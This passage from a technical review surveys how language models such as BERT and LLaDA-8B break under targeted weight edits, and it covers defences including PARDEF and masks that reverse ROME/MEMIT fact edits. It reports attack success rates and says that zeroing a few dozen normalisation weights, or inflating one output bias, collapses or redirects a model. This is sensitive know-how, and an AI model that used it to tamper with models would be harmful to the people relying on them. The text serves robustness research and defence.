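All the flips were in attention and feed-forward weights. The 48-weight edit damages LayerNorm weights in every layer, so it would be a harder case for the method that works without a clean copy, because any one layer may not stand out from the median. Removing a layer's contribution by setting α to zero would not help much either, because BERT applies LayerNorm after the residual addition and the vector would still pass through the damaged weights.

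A clean copy makes recovery easy in a model as small as BERT-base. Its LayerNorm weights number about 40,000 and take up 160 kilobytes in 32-bit format. An engineer could store a second copy of these weights and restore them from it whenever the two differ.

### Keys, codes and repeated runs

Duan and colleagues combine three mechanisms in PARDEF, the defence they designed to cover sparse, continuous and structured changes:

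- **A secret shuffle.** The software reorders the model's coordinates, and rescales some of them, according to a secret key. The outputs stay the same, but an attacker finds it harder to tell which coordinates are sensitive.
- **An error-correcting code.** The software rounds the weights to 8 bits and stores extra bits with them, which allow it to repair small errors when it loads the model.
- **Repeated runs.** For each input, the software adds slight noise to the weights five times and averages the results. If the top two answers are close, it makes 25 runs and takes a vote.

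The image classifiers tested were ResNet and VGG models and two versions of DeiT, which has a transformer architecture like BERT's. The DeiT results below cover two image collections. An attack succeeds on an image if the model classified it correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards.

| Attack on DeiT | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (100 bit flips) | 90–97% | 36–44% |
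| Structured (7 or 14 coordinates) | 85–91% | 47–54% |
| Continuous (small changes to many weights) | 40–58% | 11–19% |

The defence covers all three types, but structured attacks still succeed on about half of the images. It lowered DeiT's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points and made a typical prediction about 6 per cent slower. The older classifiers lost up to 5.3 points of accuracy, and their predictions took up to about four times as long when every input needed 25 runs. The 8-bit format cut storage by about 70 per cent.

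The software is not supposed to load a model if it finds an error it cannot repair. After 50 bit flips in the older classifiers, about a third of the damaged blocks had such errors. Most attacked models would therefore presumably fail to load, which prevents wrong answers but takes the model out of service. The success rates must come mainly from models that ran anyway.

The code cannot repair changes made after loading. With 75 bit flips, attacks on the older classifiers succeeded on 44 to 49 per cent of images if the flips came before loading, and on 68 to 75 per cent if they came afterwards.

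Duan and colleagues leave language models to future work. In BERT, the secret shuffle would probably not hide the outlier dimensions. The design doesn't allow rescaling across LayerNorm, and it uses the same order wherever residual connections join the layers. Coordinates 308 and 381 would be renumbered, but their extreme weights would still be at matching positions in every layer, so Kovaleva and colleagues' rule would still find them. The error-correcting code looks more promising, provided it covers LayerNorm, because zeroing two of a LayerNorm's 768 8-bit scaling factors would change at most 16 of 6,144 bits.

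### Reversing factual edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied edits that replace one fact with another, using ROME and MEMIT, a related method that can rewrite many facts at once. They found that zeroing one shared set of positions in the edited matrix reverses most edits, even though each edit changes the weights differently.

To find this set, they trained a mask, a grid of zeros and ones, on 3,000 edits. The training rewarded the mask for making the original answer more probable than the new one, keeping other predictions close to the original model's, and zeroing few weights. They then applied the mask to edits of other facts.

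| Method | Model | Edited matrix zeroed | Unseen edits reversed | Original top prediction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

"Reversed" means only that the original answer became more probable than the new one. The new facts covered the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask may work less well on other kinds of fact.

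Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the original facts without erasing them. After an edit, attention in the later layers sharply raises the new answer's score, while the feed-forward networks in those layers behave much as before. The mask removes most of this increase. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so the method depends heavily on the positions the mask covers.

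The repair can also do some damage. In LLaMA-3.2, MEMIT edits raised perplexity on ordinary text from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further to 12.5. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, but the mask lowered it to 25.7.

The study includes no masked language models, so its result may not carry over to the knowledge-neuron edits in BERT, which add and subtract word embeddings and may not rely on attention in the same way.

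### Training without outliers

Bondarenko and colleagues' results suggest that training can remove at least one weakness. Their BERT-base, trained with clipped softmax, had no huge activations and survived rounding to 8 bits. But they did not test the effect of zeroing its LayerNorm weights, so it could still depend on a few coordinates with moderate values.

Other results suggest that the weakness can move to different weights. When Puccetti and colleagues trained BERT-medium on text with fewer separators, the model had fewer outliers but depended more heavily on the one that remained. Training on text with more even word frequencies reduced this dependence, but the resulting model was less accurate. In the 8-bit Gemma3-12B, the weights that Guo and colleagues could attack most easily were among those left unrounded.

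If training made all coordinates equally important, zeroing any two might do as little harm as zeroing a random pair does now. An attacker would then have to zero many more weights, but could still make the model predict the same word in every gap with one very large increase to that word's output bias.

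## Do masked models that generate whole texts share the weakness?

LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion weights, stops producing sensible text when it loses one of its 4,096 coordinates. This resembles BERT's dependence on coordinates 308 and 381, although the LLaDA experiment removed activations and did not identify a specific set of weights. But LLaDA-8B tolerates noise in most of its weights better than next-token models of similar size do, if it generates its answer in enough steps.

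### Writing by filling in masks

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA with a masking rate t that varied at random from text to text. The loss for one text is

loss = −(1/t) · Σ log p(correct token | masked text)

where the sum covers the masked positions. A text with few masks adds few terms, and dividing by t makes up for this. On average, this loss is at least as high as the negative log probability that the model gives to the whole text, so lowering it trains the model to generate texts as well as to fill gaps. BERT's training always selects 15 per cent of the tokens, so BERT gets no practice with texts that consist mostly of masks.

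To answer a question, the software puts a row of masks after it and repeats three steps:

1. The model predicts a token for every mask at once.
2. The software accepts the predictions with the highest probabilities and turns the others back into masks.
3. The model predicts the remaining masks again, with the accepted tokens as extra context.

An answer of 256 tokens written in 64 rounds gains four tokens per round. More rounds take longer but usually give better text.

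Nie and colleagues call the second step remasking, but it applies only to predictions made in the current round, so an accepted token stays until the end. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) calls this the "failure to remask" and traces it to the sampling formula, which gives an accepted token no chance of changing.

An early error can therefore cause later ones. If an edited model is completing "She poured the tea into the ___ and took a ___" and fills the first gap with "senate", "vote" may then fit the second gap better than "sip". When BERT fills a single gap, no later predictions depend on the word it chooses.

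Some decoders can revise tokens they have already filled in. In *Finish First, Perfect Later*, Tian, Cui and colleagues (2025) used the first half of the rounds to produce a full draft. In each remaining round, they re-masked a random share of the draft, falling from 80 to 40 per cent, and had the model predict those positions again. With the same total number of rounds, LLaDA's average score on five tests rose from 21.3 to 24.5, and Dream, another diffusion model, improved from 29.0 to 34.6.

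LLaDA2.1, a later version, can replace an accepted token directly with another. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) objects that it was trained to do this on random wrong tokens, whereas the model's own mistakes are usually plausible and fit the surrounding words. The paper proposes turning suspect tokens back into masks instead. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), such corrections are also a new way to use extra computing time, because each additional round gives the model another chance to fix an error.

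These methods probably offer limited protection against a weight edit, since the new prediction comes from the same edited weights. They could help if the edited model still chooses "cup" once it has more context, but not if the edit makes "senate" the top prediction in every context.

### One channel in LLaDA-8B

Conzelmann and colleagues ran 128 long web texts through LLaDA-8B, with random shares of the tokens masked, and recorded the activations in each layer. Channel 3848 ("channel" is their word for a coordinate) had very large values at every position through roughly the first half of the layers, up to five times those of the next-largest outlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, a next-token model with nearly the same architecture, the channel with the largest values changed in almost every layer.

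They then removed the largest channel from each model and tested the models on a small part of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Channel removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 3848 | 83% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 291 | 83% | 79% |

One problem is to work out what a man must pay for 16 glasses if every second glass is cheaper. Without channel 3848, LLaDA answered with the word "buy" over and over. Conzelmann and colleagues report loops of this kind regardless of the prompt, so the damage extends far beyond arithmetic. The subset is small, but a fall from 83 per cent to zero is too large to be chance.

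Despite the Llama result, next-token models can also be vulnerable to sparse edits. Subramanian and colleagues made Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, collapse by zeroing three "super weights".

The same channel also makes LLaDA's layers look alike. Conzelmann and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors in different layers, and found nearly identical vectors across stretches of more than 15 early layers. Much of the similarity disappeared when they left channel 3848 out of the calculation. The remaining channels were still more alike across layers than Llama's, which suggests that the early layers are partly redundant.

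### Did they remove activations or weights?

Conzelmann and colleagues write that they "pruned" or "ablated" an activation channel, but do not specify how, in which layers, or whether they changed any stored weights. The result therefore shows that LLaDA depends on the channel, but not how many weights would have to change.

LLaDA has 32 layers, each with an RMSNorm before attention and another before the feed-forward network, plus one RMSNorm after the last layer. Each RMSNorm has one scaling factor per channel, so a roughly equivalent edit, zeroing the factors for channel 3848, would change 65 weights, or one in 123 million.

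This edit would not have quite the same effect as setting the activation itself to zero. RMSNorm divides every channel by

rms = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x₄₀₉₆²) / 4,096)

A toy vector with one value of 100 and 4,095 values of 1 or −1 has an rms of 1.86. Setting the large value to zero lowers the rms to 1.00, so the other channels become 86 per cent larger after normalisation. Zeroing only that channel's scaling factor removes the channel from the output but leaves the 100 in the rms calculation, so the other channels keep their size.

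An experimenter could instead zero the weights that produce the channel's values. That would mean zeroing 4,096 weights in each layer's attention output, or about 131,000 across all layers, plus more in the feed-forward networks and embeddings. Removing channel 3848 could therefore be a much sparser edit than the one that damages BERT, or not particularly sparse, depending on the method.

### A learned constant

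Conzelmann and colleagues suggest that the channel works like a constant bias that LLaDA has learned. If its value is about the same for every token, it adds about the same amount to a given sum in the next matrix multiplication each time, as a bias would. Such a channel would carry no information about the particular text, but the later weights would have adapted to it.

The channel's values support this reading, since they are large at all positions, hardly change from one round of unmasking to the next, and look similar whether or not the text contains masks. However, the paper's abstract calls the channel an "indispensable carrier of information", which is a poor description of a constant. Replacing the channel's values with their average, instead of zero, would test whether the channel is a constant. If it is, LLaDA should still work.

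It is also unclear why LLaDA developed this channel. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute it to overtraining of the early layers, where the weight matrices have a few unusually dominant directions. To test whether the training task matters, they trained two models with 160 million weights on the same 100 billion tokens, one to predict the next token and one to fill in masks. The average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the masked model and 0.818 in the next-token model. Neither the large channel nor the collapse appeared at this size, so the comparison supports the claim about similar layers but does not explain the origin of channel 3848.

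Like LLaDA, Dream generates text by filling in masks, but its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a next-token model, and its layers still resemble Qwen's. Masked training therefore does not always produce LLaDA's pattern. Conzelmann and colleagues know of no large diffusion model other than LLaDA that was trained entirely from scratch, so the finding comes from a single model.

### Noise in most of the weights

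Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested a very different kind of change. They were interested in analogue chips, which save energy by multiplying numbers inside the memory but store each weight slightly wrongly. They modelled the error as

new weight = old weight × (1 + σZ)

where Z is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At σ = 0.15, about two-thirds of the weights move by less than 15 per cent of their value. The noise covers the matrices in attention and the feed-forward networks, but not the embeddings or the output head, and it stays the same while the model writes an answer.

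The table gives results at a noise level of 0.15, measured partly on a cluster of 16 chips. The diffusion models used 256 rounds.

| Size and measure | Next-token model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights, loss | 3.412 → 3.451 | 3.465 → 3.494 |
| 125 million weights, loss | 3.183 → 3.207 | 3.236 → 3.242 |
| 8 billion weights, GSM8K accuracy | 74.8% → 51.2% | 70.2% → 62.8% |

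The last row compares Llama-3-8B with LLaDA-8B. Llama lost 23.6 points and LLaDA 7.4, but the two differ in more than how they generate text. Llama was trained on 6.5 times as many tokens, for example, and their prompts contained different numbers of worked examples.

Only the two smaller pairs compared models with the same training set-up. The masked model did slightly better in both. At 45 million weights, the noise raised perplexity by about 4 per cent in the next-token model and 3 per cent in the masked one. These controlled comparisons agree in direction with the LLaDA result, but they do not show that the training task explains the size of that result.

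In a separate simulation, Feng and colleagues raised the noise to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They compared the average scores of two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with those of two next-token models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The next-token models started ahead but had lost their lead when the noise reached 0.1. At 0.3, the diffusion models led on all eight tests, by 20 to 45 points.

LLaDA's tolerance depends heavily on the number of rounds.

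| Rounds | GSM8K accuracy without noise | With noise of 0.15 | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| 128 | 64.2% | 50.3% | 21.7% |
| 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 10.5% |
| 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% | 3.9% |

Llama lost 31.6 per cent of its accuracy at the same noise level, and LLaDA lost a larger share with only 64 rounds. Increasing the rounds from 64 to 512 removes most of the harm but takes nearly eight times as long.

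### Why more rounds help

Feng and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds simply average out the errors. They drew new noise in every round, which should have helped if averaging were the reason, but it gave no consistent advantage over keeping the same noise.

The experimenters found more support for an explanation based on timing. A next-token model has to choose each word immediately, while a diffusion model can fill in the easy words first and the uncertain ones once it has more context. When the experimenters forced the 45-million-weight model to accept a token eight rounds later, the mismatch after that point fell from 0.835 to 0.265.

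More context also widens the gap between the correct word and the most likely alternative. Noise narrowed this gap by at most 0.541 in log probability, which cuts the odds of the correct word against the alternative by about 42 per cent. Correct context widened it by considerably more. But waiting helps only if the tokens already accepted are mostly sensible. In the small model, the gap was only 0.02 with random words as context, compared with up to 0.56 with the model's own accepted tokens.

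This may be why extra rounds do not help LLaDA recover after channel 3848 is removed. Conzelmann and colleagues set the model to accept one token per round, which gave it many rounds. But if most positions favour "buy", each accepted token makes the context worse. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured this chain of events in LLaDA.

### Why the same model fails without one channel

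Noise and removal also affect the channel differently. Suppose a neuron receives 10 from the constant channel and between −2 and 2 from the text, and is active when the total is positive. With noise of 0.15 on the weight connecting the channel to the neuron, the 10 usually becomes a value between 8.5 and 11.5, and the neuron stays active for every text. If the channel is removed, the neuron is active only when the text's contribution is positive, so a part of the computation that was fixed now varies with the text.

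Noise would have to cancel the weight completely to do the same damage. That requires a draw 6.7 standard deviations below the mean, which has a chance of about 1 in 75 billion for each weight. The channel also feeds thousands of weights in every layer, and their errors are independent. Random noise of this kind will practically never remove a channel, however many weights it changes.

The form of the noise also means that a good result in this test is little evidence of robustness to targeted edits. The noise is proportional to each weight, so it cannot turn a small weight into a large one, as flipping an exponent bit can. It is applied to the large matrices but not to RMSNorm's scaling factors, which are the closest counterparts of the LayerNorm weights that BERT depends on.

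### Storing the model with fewer bits

Rounding weights to fewer bits is another dense change, and it reduces LLaDA's accuracy only slightly. Conzelmann and colleagues stored both models' weights in 3 bits with GPTQ, a method that adjusts the remaining weights to offset each rounding error. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 1.8 per cent in LLaDA and by 64.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets dLLMs*, found a similar drop in the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA but a larger one in the base version. They also rounded the activations. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent.

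| What they rounded | Method | LLaDA-8B base | LLaDA-8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 69.7 | 78.5 |
| Weights to 4 bits | GPTQ | 68.5 | 78.8 |
| Weights to 3 bits | GPTQ | 63.3 | 76.4 |
| Weights and activations to 8 bits | SmoothQuant | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| Weights and activations to 4 bits | SmoothQuant | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Weights and activations to 4 bits | DuQuant | 64.4 | 77.3 |

Using 3-bit weights harms code writing more than arithmetic. The instruct model's average score on two coding tests fell from 37.6 to 32.1.

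The collapse in the fifth row shows how large activations can make rounding inaccurate. Four bits allow 16 levels. If most values in a vector lie between −1 and 1 and one is 100, evenly spaced levels are 6.7 apart, so all the ordinary values round to the same level. This preserves the outlier but loses the rest of the vector, the reverse of removing channel 3848. SmoothQuant reduces the problem by shifting part of the range from the activations to the weights, but that was not enough here. DuQuant, which rotates the vectors as Liu and Chen's defence does, kept most of the accuracy.

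Lin and colleagues found the most extreme values at the input to the second feed-forward matrix. These values appeared at more tokens than in next-token models, where they usually affect only a few. Conzelmann and colleagues similarly found that LLaDA's large channel is present at every position, although the two groups looked at different points in the layer.

Dream tolerates rounding less well than LLaDA does. On the four general tests that Lin and colleagues ran on both models, 3-bit weights lowered the average from 71.2 to 64.1 in Dream, but only from 65.5 to 64.3 in the base version of LLaDA. This may be because Dream began as a next-token model.

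Xu and Yang (2025), in *DLLMQuant*, compared LLaDA's activations before and after rounding and found that the difference grew from one generation round to the next, particularly at 4 bits. Much of the difference came from the step in which attention multiplies its shares by the value vectors. This growth seems to conflict with the noise experiments, in which Feng and colleagues found that more rounds reduced the harm.

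Both findings can be right, because the studies measured different things. Xu and Yang tracked the error within a run, where mistakes from each round carry into the next. Feng and colleagues compared finished answers from short and long runs, and a long run accepts fewer tokens at a time. Xu and Yang also rounded the activations, which adds new errors in every round.

### LLaDA beside BERT

| | BERT-base | LLaDA-8B |
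|---|---|---|
| Weights | 110 million | 8.02 billion |
| Coordinates removed | 2 of 768 | 1 of 4,096 |
| Method | zeroing 48 LayerNorm weights across all layers | removing activations, layers not specified |
| Damage | perplexity from 10 to 93 | GSM8K accuracy from 83% to 0% |
| Control | 1,000 random draws in the same model | the largest channel of another model |
| Typical output afterwards | common or unrelated words | one word repeated |

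In both models, a tiny share of the coordinates has large values in many layers, and the model cannot work without these coordinates. Both models also tolerate the loss of many other weights. When Conzelmann and colleagues deleted half of the weights with a method that spares those connected to very active channels, LLaDA kept almost twice as much accuracy on GSM8K as Llama.

The damage is hard to compare because perplexity measures predictions at single gaps, whereas a GSM8K answer is right only if a long chain of tokens leads to the correct number. An edit that made LLaDA only somewhat worse at each gap could still lower its GSM8K score a great deal. The repeated "buy" suggests that the damage was much worse than that, but measuring LLaDA's masked-word loss with and without channel 3848 would allow a direct comparison.

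GPT-2 normalises before each sublayer (pre-LN), which probably helped it withstand the loss of one coordinate. LLaDA does the same and still fails, so pre-LN alone is not enough to protect a model. The residual connection may protect a coordinate from an edit in one place but not from removal throughout the model.

The causes may also differ. BERT's outliers seem to help attention heads leave tokens unchanged by attending to separators and punctuation. Conzelmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models still worked well without such attention-absorbing tokens. LLaDA's channel is also large at every token, so unused attention is a less obvious explanation for it.

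The most useful missing experiment on LLaDA would be to zero the 65 scaling factors of channel 3848 and then do the same for randomly chosen channels. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how exceptional channel 3848 is. Repeating the test on Dream would show whether a diffusion model that began as a next-token model has the same weakness.

Results from BERT and LLaDA don't establish how ModernBERT would respond to a sparse edit. ModernBERT fills single gaps like BERT but normalises before each sublayer like LLaDA. It also has no LayerNorm biases, so Kovaleva and colleagues' rule, which normally uses both LayerNorm weights and biases, could use only the weights. Rozner and Shain updated ModernBERT, but their updates were not sparse. Removing one coordinate from every LayerNorm in ModernBERT-base would mean zeroing about 45 weights. There are only 768 coordinates, so an experimenter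 could remove each in turn and measure the loss on masked words.
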